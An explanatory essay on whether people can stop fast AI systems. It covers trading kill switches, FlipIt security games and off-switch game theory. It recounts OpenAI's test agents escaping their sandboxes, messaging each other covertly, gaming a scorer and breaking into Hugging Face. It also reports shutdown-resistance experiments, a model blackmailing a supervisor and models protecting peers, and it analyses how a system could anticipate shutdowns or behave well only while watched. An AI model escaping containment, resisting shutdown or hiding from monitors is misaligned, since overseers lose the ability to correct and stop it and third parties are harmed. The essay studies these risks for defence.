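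Since 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once in an emergency (Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589). They also need automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages they send. If an algorithm repeats a trade more than a set number of times, the firm's system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

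EU firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate, five seconds was enough for about 7,400 trades. A kill switch couldn't have undone those trades, because it cancels only unfilled orders. The limits applied before an order leaves the firm therefore matter most, because people set them in advance and nobody has to react in time.

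### AI agents that trade

Regulators have recently begun to ask whether these rules will be enough for AI agents, which can devise trading strategies as well as carry them out. So far they are mostly worried about what could happen, not what has happened. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

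Two months later, Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, said that AI agents bring new risks mainly because they can do things "at pace", according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). She said the regulator would apply its existing rules, which hold senior managers responsible for what goes wrong.

The Bank of England has been studying herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was running simulations and had rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that it was waiting to see what happened. One such effort is the Bank for International Settlements' *Project Logos* (2026), in which central banks watch agents built on large language models manage portfolios in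 a simulated market.

Herding is a different danger from sniping. If a thousand agents sell on the same news, they could together push prices down before any person has decided how to respond, without needing to see what the others are doing. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents might also collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of standing offers. Collusion would be a particular problem for batch auctions, which protect slow traders only while fast ones compete with each other.

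Firms still give their agents little freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of UK financial firms, including some that don't trade. Of the firms that answered in full, some 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in the most important parts of the financial system was still limited, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

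In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She asked whether markets will need new guardrails that limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a crash, similar to the circuit breakers that already pause trading when prices move too far. She also said that having a person check everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic.

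## What has cyber defence shown?

An exchange can hold auctions so that slow traders don't lose to fast ones, but nobody can impose a rule like that on an intruder. A company has to set up its computer network before anyone attacks it, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like.

### The defender usually moves first

A network's set-up includes which machines face the internet, which software they run and who has a password for what. An attacker can test much of this from outside, and the defender can't rebuild everything after every test. Game theorists who study the protection of buildings and other physical infrastructure make the defender the leader and the attacker the follower, according to *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015). In those models the defender picks a mixed strategy, such as random patrol routes, so the attacker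 knows how likely each route is but not which one will be used. Random choices are harder to arrange for a network, because its settings usually stay the same for months.

Once an intruder is inside, the two sides may take turns. If the defender cancels a stolen password, the intruder can switch to another it stole earlier. If the defender disconnects a machine, the intruder can carry on from the next. The defender can prevent any response by finding every foothold and removing them all at once. Removing them one at a time reveals what the defender knows. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, note that defenders often hide that they have found an intruder for this reason. They also point out that an attacker can detect a password reset by trying to log in, while the defender doesn't learn from the reset whether anyone had stolen the old password.

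### A game of secret takeovers

FlipIt is a game in which two players compete for control of something, such as a server or a password. Each player has a button that takes control if the other player has it and otherwise leaves control unchanged. Every press carries a fixed penalty. Neither player sees the other's presses, and a player finds out who had control only by pressing. A player's score is the fraction of time it has control, minus the penalties for its presses.

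Suppose both players press at regular intervals, each starting at a random moment. If the slower one presses *s* times a day and the faster one *f* times, the slower player has control for this fraction of the time:

*s* / (2*f*)

The faster player's presses divide time into intervals of length 1/*f*. The slower player presses in a fraction *s*/*f* of these intervals, on average halfway through, and then keeps control until the interval ends. If a defender resets a server every week and an attacker breaks in every day, the defender controls it 1/14 of the time, or about 7%. If the speeds are reversed, the defender controls it 93% of the time.

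A fast enough defender can make attacks pointless. Suppose breaking into a server costs the attacker as much as ten hours of control are worth. If the defender resets the server more often than every 20 hours, each break-in gives the attacker less than ten hours of control on average, so the attacker does better by giving up. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should move fast, but this is worthwhile only if each move costs little. They see promise in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that staff can wipe and restore from a clean copy.

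When both sides press regularly, their costs also determine how much of the time each ends up in control. If a reset costs the defender a tenth of what a break-in costs the attacker, the attacker has control 5% of the time. If the costs are equal, each side has control half the time, and its presses cost as much as it gains from that control.

Regular timing is dangerous if the attacker can learn it. If a defender resets the server every Sunday at midnight, an attacker can break in a minute later and keep control for almost the whole week. *QFlip* (2019) describes a player that uses reinforcement learning to adapt its timing to its opponent's. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest resetting at random moments, so that a reset is equally likely in the next minute however long ago the last one was. The attacker then can't use the time of the last reset to predict the next one, and can do no better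 than attack at regular intervals.

This protection is weaker if the attacker sees each reset as it happens. Suppose the attacker in the example above breaks back in an hour after every reset. To make this unprofitable, the defender must reset the server more often than every 11 hours, instead of every 20. If an AI system also cut the cost of a break-in from ten hours' worth of control to one, the defender would have to reset the server more often than every two hours. Lowering the cost of attacks may therefore matter as much as speeding them up.

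FlipIt describes an attacker who wants lasting control, which van Dijk and colleagues distinguish from a one-time mission. A thief who has copied a file keeps the copy even after the defender takes back the server. To prevent the theft, the defender has to respond before the copying is finished.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is an unusually well-documented case of AI agents attacking a real organisation. The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program. The agents worked in sandboxes, or isolated environments, and were supposed to have no internet access beyond an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI had switched off some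 of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents given such tasks looked for other ways to pass.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the package server. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to it. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. While restoring it, investigators found signs of the break-in. They took the server offline and, early on 6 July, brought up a rebuilt one without the shared password or the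 route that the agents had exploited.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what happened next. The first of the new runs they studied began at about 21:00 on 7 July (all times are UTC). Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server by 00:06 the next morning and had a new message board by 16:01. They now wrote their notes as folder names, having previously left them in files. OpenAI's repair kept them from communicating for less than three days, and for only about 19 hours of the new runs.

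These agents weren't deliberately countering OpenAI's repair. The rebuild had erased the old messages, and the agent that started the busiest new board didn't know about any earlier one. It was stuck on an impossible task, noticed that it could create folders, and used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and tens of thousands of agents then tried whatever was left. But the research model had been in training while the earlier boards existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea come more readily.

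About 1,200 agents used the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that these agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the test's solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that proved success, but expected a scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed just by handing in the codes.

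| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine discloses internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |
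| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) peak at 7,677 on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026).

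This pace is not superhuman. At the 19 seconds per response mentioned earlier, a single copy of GPT-6.1-sol could have matched the average pace, though not the peak. The agents' advantage came from working day and night, trying many routes at once and sharing what they found. Credentials from the first disclosure on 11 July were on the message board 26 minutes later. The share of active agents involved in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90% within the day. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

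### Where the time went

The break-in began on a Saturday, and the agents had access to Hugging Face's systems for almost two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so the company probably noticed on Monday 13 July. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools gave warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time or raised their priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

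The two-day delay had almost nothing to do with human reaction time. When Hugging Face cut off access, the remaining agents did little in response. Wijk and colleagues describe one that took the error message as a sign that the server was overloaded and decided to wait, and another that posted on the message board that its access no longer worked. But this is a weak test of how well AI agents can respond to containment, because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped more than a day earlier.

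OpenAI took longer to notice, even though it was running the agents. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, it received an alert about agents attacking its own systems, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after that. In those hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took over an underlying machine and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two during its own response, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

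The most damaging delay may have come on 27 June, two weeks before the first disclosure from Hugging Face's systems. Staff had noticed the activity, found its source and decided to let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The people involved didn't understand how serious the activity was, so faster reactions wouldn't have helped here.

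The agents also weren't really competing with the defenders. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to deceive the automated scorer, but there was little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Agents that were watching for a human response could have spent the two days inside Hugging Face preparing other ways back in. The incident is therefore good evidence that organisations can be very slow to notice AI agents, but weaker evidence of what happens when the agents know that people are trying to stop them.

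### How fast do intruders move in 2026?

Security firms measure "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to its first move towards other machines. CrowdStrike (2026), a US security company, found that criminal groups took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) adds that the average was 65% faster than the year before, and that in one intrusion the attackers began extracting data within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but it also sees many real intrusions.

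By this measure, OpenAI's agents may have been slow. They first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 on 11 July, and noze dates their takeover of the server it ran on to 19:53, nearly four hours later. The comparison is rough because these steps don't exactly match CrowdStrike's definition. Still, a defender who is too slow to stop OpenAI's agents would also be too slow to stop many human criminals.

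OpenAI's timeline also shows how quickly agents can exploit a flaw. On 11 July, an agent prepared its first malicious file at 03:12 and got internal data out of Hugging Face at 04:38. Agents prepared a more powerful attack at 15:31, and it worked 36 minutes later.

Repairs took much longer. Agents exploited an unknown flaw in the package server on 26 June, but the software's developer couldn't have begun a fix until OpenAI reported the flaw on 6 July, ten days later. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, writes that the release notes for a later version credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws.

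A published software flaw remains dangerous until the defender installs the fix. Publication informs attackers as well as defenders, and attackers can then check which defenders haven't acted. On 19 July, agents found that a machine at OpenAI was running software with a recently published flaw. They obtained an existing attack for that flaw and adapted it to the machine.

### Which responses can defenders leave to machines?

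Defenders already use AI to sort alerts and read records. Hugging Face first detected the intrusion through a system built on language models, which separated real signals from routine noise. AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says the reconstruction took hours instead of the usual days.

People still make most of the decisions to stop an attack, which is a bigger step than detecting one. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of many of its models and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. At the peak rate on 11 July, the agents took about 160 actions in half an hour. OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody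 answers the alert quickly.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate seems plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert also only helps if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

Automatic responses can be wrong. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own computers. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

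How certain a machine should be before acting depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose that shutting down a service costs £10,000, whether or not there is an intruder, and that waiting for a person to deal with a real intruder costs £1 million. An automatic shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of a real intrusion is above 1%. But if only one alert in 1,000 is real and the machine shuts down the service each time, it spends £10 million for every £1 million it saves. An attacker who knows what triggers the shutdown could also set it off deliberately, as the ride-hailing drivers did with higher fares.

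The best responses to automate are therefore those that take little effort and can be reversed. Staff can reissue a cancelled password or reconnect an isolated machine if the alert was false. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts replacing credentials in bulk and replacing servers instead of repairing them among the measures that worked at Hugging Face. In FlipIt terms, these measures make the defender's moves take less effort. Wiping a machine is harder to undo and can destroy evidence. Hugging Face could reconstruct so much of the attack because it retrieved the agents' own records from an outside machine they had used as a base.

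A defence system that can act without people is also a valuable target. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with enough access to such a tool might switch off alerts or use its automatic responses against the defender.

### Would AI on both sides even things out?

If the defender's AI system reacts as fast as the attacker's, each side makes the latest move half the time in the version of matching pennies where both sides keep turning their coins. The same is true in FlipIt when both players press equally often. But a defender needs more than equal speed, because controlling its own network only half the time is a terrible result for a company, especially if an intruder can start copying data within four minutes.

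Defenders have the advantage of choosing how their network is built, and they can use AI agents to look for its weaknesses before anyone attacks. OpenAI plans to do this continuously in its research systems. But an attacker may need only a few serious weaknesses, so defenders have to fix nearly all of them. The worst part of the break-in at Hugging Face depended on an account that somebody had mistakenly given administrator rights over several groups of machines. noze quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more damaging for defenders.

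Fast analysis can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to study some 1,300 transcripts in six days, which people couldn't have done in that time. But the model made errors that the researchers didn't catch for a while, such as missing a large amount of data. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was studying, and its description of one act didn't make clear that the act was plainly deceptive. Since agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, the researchers couldn't rule out that it was misleading them on purpose. A defender that relied on AI to keep up with an intruder would have even less time to check the AI's work.

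The safest defences work without the defender having to react. If an account has no rights over other machines, an intruder who steals its password can't use it to control them, however fast the intruder is. In the terms used earlier, the defender is alpha-effective for keeping those machines out of reach by that route. Such guarantees depend on how well the defender knows the network. OpenAI thought its sandboxes kept the agents off the internet, but the agents could reach it through the package server. The company now recommends several independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to let an intruder through.

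## Can people still switch off an AI that sees the order coming?

OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026 by ending the tests they were taking, and the agents seem to have done little to prevent this. An AI system that noticed the preparations and had a reason to keep running could use the time before the shutdown to respond.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI system would let a person switch it off. In the game, the AI system moves first and has three choices: act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the system off. The system's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

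Suppose an AI system has drafted an email offering a discount to all of a shop's customers. The email has a 70% chance of earning the manager £100 and a 30% chance of costing the manager £150. The manager can tell which by reading it, but the AI system can't.

| The AI system's choice | Good email (70%) | Bad email (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it at once | +£100 | −£150 | +£25 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
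| Show it to the manager and wait | +£100 | 0 | +£70 |

The system does best by waiting, because the manager will stop the email only if it would lose money. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the system thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

The result weakens if the manager makes mistakes. If the manager is wrong with probability *e*, waiting is worth 70 − 115*e* pounds on average, so the system should still wait unless *e* is above 39%. But if the system is 99% sure that the email is good, it should wait only if *e* is below 1.5%. A confident AI system therefore has little reason to defer to a fallible person. Sometimes that is right, as when a toddler tries to switch off a self-driving car.

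The game also assumes that nothing happens while the manager is deciding. Suppose the software shows the manager the email and sends it one second later, but the manager needs ten seconds to read it. The off switch is then useless, and the manager's average gain falls from £70 to £25. The proof shows that an AI system with the right goal would prefer to wait, but a deadline might not leave it enough time.

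A different part of the result fails if the AI system can tell what the manager will do. Suppose it can read the manager's messages. It can then cancel the email itself if a message calls it a mistake, and send it otherwise. This earns £70 on average with or without an off switch, so the system no longer gains anything by keeping the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their model, the person's decision is the system's only source of information about what the person wants. With other sources, the system might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

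The AI system may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that, in this case, even a system helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid shutdown. Letting them communicate a little can make the system defer less.

The discussion so far assumes an AI system that wants what the person wants. A system with a goal of its own may have a reason to resist, and it loses less by resisting if it can see the order coming. Suppose staying on is worth 100 to the system, people try to switch it off one time in 20, and preparing to resist sets it back 10 because staff may notice. A system that can't see the order coming has to prepare every time, so it gives up 10 to save 5 on average and does better by not resisting. A system that can see the order coming gives up 10 only when it is about to lose 100. It would also behave perfectly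 in the other 19 cases, so staff who watched it only then would learn nothing about what it would do when they tried to switch it off.

### Games in which people can't override the AI

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each step, the AI system either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". They choose at the same time, because a person can't watch every decision.

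| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system plays** | Action goes ahead | Action goes ahead |
| **AI system asks** | Action goes ahead | Person can change the action or shut the system down |

The person can't override the system once it plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations in which forcing the system to stop would be infeasible or too costly. As with the two-key door described earlier, a correction needs both the AI system's request and the person's attention. Seeing the person's choice first would give the system no extra power, because it can already avoid any correction by not asking.

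The person's safety in this game therefore depends on the system's incentives. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the AI system gains by acting alone more often, the person can't be worse off. One condition is that when either player changes its own plan, a single shared score must change by exactly as much as that player gains or loses. Designers are supposed to make this true by setting the rewards and penalties. In a simulation, an AI system whose usual route crossed lava learned to ask near the lava, and a simulated person learned to oversee it there. The system then reached its goal without touching the lava. The result is encouraging for systems whose rewards designers control, but offers no protection against a system that has learned some other goal.

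Even when a person and an AI share a goal, the person may fail to stop a harmful action. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, the grab is worth 430 on average. If a bracket is broken, it is worth −840. The robot can see that the bracket is broken, but its operator only knows that there is a 30% chance of this. She expects to gain 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot grabs the item without asking, and the load will probably fall.

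If the operator knew that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop it, and they would lose only the 100. Tong also shows how the operator could learn this over repeated rounds. But she still couldn't override a robot that chose not to ask.

### How many actions fit into a shutdown?

A shutdown has several stages. Someone has to notice a problem, decide to stop the system, and give the order. The order then has to reach the right computers and take effect. The times in this table are assumptions about a company with staff on duty, not measurements. The table is also based on the assumption that each agent takes one action every ten seconds, about as fast as the slower of the leading agents in the games described earlier.

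| Stage | Assumed time | Actions by one agent | Actions by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 hours | 720 | 720,000 |
| Deciding | 30 minutes | 180 | 180,000 |
| Ordering | 5 minutes | 30 | 30,000 |
| Transmitting | 1 second | 0 | 100 |
| Taking effect | 1 minute | 6 | 6,000 |
| **Total** | **2 hours 36 minutes** | **936** | **936,100** |

These times may be optimistic. OpenAI stopped its tests on 19 July five and a half hours after an alert, long enough for each agent to take about 2,000 actions at this rate.

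An agent can't respond to a shutdown that nobody has thought of yet, so its 720 actions in the first stage simply continue what it was already doing. If it can read the staff's messages, it might learn about the shutdown when they start discussing it, which leaves time for 216 actions. If it learns only when the order reaches its computers, it has time for six. A company that keeps the discussion private could therefore cut the number of actions the agent can take in response by 97% without deciding any faster.

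Most of these actions won't matter if the company can undo them. Staff can restore edited files from a backup, though restoring hundreds of thousands might take weeks. An action matters more if its effects outlast the shutdown and nobody can reverse them. Examples include publishing private data, deleting the only copy of a record, and starting a program on a computer the company doesn't control.

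Suppose one in 200 of the agent's ordinary actions is irreversible. It would take about five such actions during the whole shutdown, and probably none in the last minute. But an agent that is trying to resist could make all six of its actions in that minute irreversible. The harm it could do would then depend on what it has permission to do. If the company's bank holds every payment for three hours, for example, staff would still have 24 minutes after the shutdown to cancel even the first payment the agent made during it. Slowing down a few dangerous actions may be easier than making the whole organisation faster.

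### Would an AI system have a reason to resist?

Speed gives an AI system time to respond to a shutdown, but it doesn't give the system a reason to resist. Knight Capital's faulty software was very fast but did nothing to prevent its shutdown. The usual argument that more capable systems would resist is based on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't do much towards most goals once it is off.

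Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to this argument because a system may have many goals at once. One might be to respect people's wishes, which could outweigh the reason to stay on. The argument is especially incomplete for the cases that worry people most, because a catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals a system might have.

Thorstad also discusses a more formal argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who considers an agent that can change the chance that someone presses its off button. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and its choices are consistent in several ways, it will always try to prevent the press. The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad compares this with a dog that has picked up something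 disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference seems to depend on whether its owner has asked, and an AI system's preferences might depend on requests in the same way.

These objections show that resistance isn't inevitable, but researchers have to run tests to find out which preferences a particular system has.

### What the shutdown experiments found

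In the best-known experiment, whose results Thorstad summarises, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models at the time, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when they added that this instruction took priority over all others.

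Thorstad thinks the experiment is weak evidence for a catastrophe. It used one task in which nobody could be harmed, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by giving more precise instructions. The models complied even when told that a more capable system would replace them.

Resistance that disappears when the instructions change probably comes from the model trying to finish its assigned task rather than from a strong drive to survive. But a model that keeps working after an order to stop is a problem whatever the reason, and people can't count on having written the right instructions before they need them. The motive matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions should help if a model is confused about its priorities, but not if it has a strong goal of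 its own.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a wider range of tasks. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, inserted a shutdown request at a random point, and asked seven models how they would continue. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the right person. Across 63,000 tests, models refused, postponed the shutdown or kept working in 0.8% of responses for one set of tasks, 3.6% for another, and 1.4% for recordings of real developers at work.

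The second set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2, produced the most resistance. The researchers also used it to test how models responded when they couldn't check a request, and when someone had hidden a fake shutdown request in a file.

| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
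| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of the apparent resistance was therefore reasonable caution. An attacker can easily switch off a model that obeys any text telling it to stop, and the models that most often obeyed unsigned requests also tended to fall for the fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't check and none of those it could.

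Doubt about whether a request is genuine doesn't explain all the noncompliance, though. In the recordings of real developers, about 61% of the noncompliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or was nearly done. When a request mentioned that the budget was almost gone, Kimi K3 treated that as a reason to hurry. In the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of the models that didn't stop issued their next command without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

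Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, also found low rates. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an approved method and a useful shortcut, which was usually forbidden. Some shortcuts involved tampering with shutdown controls, and others taking money or computing time. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the approved method couldn't succeed. Telling the models that the task was critical had no comparable effect. This also suggests that when current models resist shutdown, they mostly do so to finish their work.

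None of these rates measure how often a model would act before the order arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score in their test. An older Anthropic experiment comes closer to this case. In Thorstad's description, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to switch it off at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The model was responding to signs of a shutdown rather than to an order, and it had hours to act. The scene was artificial and the model is now more than a year old, so the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is today.

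An AI system might also act to protect another. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew the others existed. The researchers suggested that the models may be copying human behaviour or avoiding harm to others. If that is right, a company that uses one AI system to monitor another shouldn't assume the monitor will report everything it sees.

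### Shutting down without warning

Staff could avoid warning the AI system by discussing the shutdown in person, away from any device it can read, and then stop all of its copies at once by cutting the power or the network. In the example above, this leaves each agent six actions instead of 216, or none if the power goes off immediately.

A sudden stop causes problems even when the system isn't resisting. It can leave a database half-updated or a machine running with nothing to control it. Customers get no time to switch to something else. The decision also gets less scrutiny, because staff can't consult widely without increasing the risk that the system finds out. Secrecy may be hard in a company whose AI agents already read its email and manage its calendars.

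Frequent drills might help. If a company often stopped its agents without warning and then restarted them, staff would learn what breaks. Drills would also expose an agent that resisted whenever it saw signs of a shutdown, before a real emergency. But this works only if the agent can't tell a drill from the real thing.

### Permission that lapses

People can also set up an AI system to stop unless they keep renewing its permission to run. They can then switch it off by withholding the renewal, which leaves no order for the system to intercept. The system may not detect the decision until the renewal fails to arrive.

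Researchers have proposed building this into computer chips, mainly to enforce export controls. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a design in which a regulator issues a licence, a small signed file that allows one particular chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip counts down and halts at zero unless it has another licence. Each licence has a number, so nobody can use it twice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which a chip without a valid licence might run at reduced capacity instead of stopping.

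*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each one blocks an essential part of the chip's work unless it has recently received permission, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. The paper favors this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

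How well this works depends on how long each permission lasts. If licences last an hour and people decide at a random moment to stop renewing them, the system runs for another 30 minutes on average and an hour at most. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take up to 360 more actions in that time, compared with up to six if licences last one minute.

Short licences make accidental stoppages more likely. A data centre with 10,000 chips and hourly licences needs 240,000 renewals a day. If one in 10,000 renewals fails, chips will stop 24 times a day, and a job that uses all of them together might stall each time. The 2024 design would let chips store several licences to avoid needless interruptions. But a chip that holds 24 hourly licences can run for a day after people stop issuing new ones, which is long enough for 8,640 actions.

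Companies will also be tempted to automate the renewals. If a program renews every licence unless somebody intervenes, people again have to notice a problem and act in time, which removes the benefit. Even if people renew the licences themselves, an AI system that is trying to stay on might deceive or persuade them, or steal the key that signs the licences. It could also do serious harm before a licence runs out. Whoever issues the licences can stop everyone's chips, which gives the issuer a lot of power and makes it a target for attackers. The approach seems most useful where an unexpected stop does little damage, such as in research and testing, and least useful in a hospital or a power grid.

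### The AI Kill Switch Act

US members of Congress Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would require companies to be able to switch off their AI systems. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face two days earlier.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, or shut it down completely.

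The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include cases where an AI system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. As Anadolu explains, the company would carry out the order, because the government wouldn't have a button of its own. The response would have to be proportionate, and might begin with slowing the system down or disabling one of its abilities.

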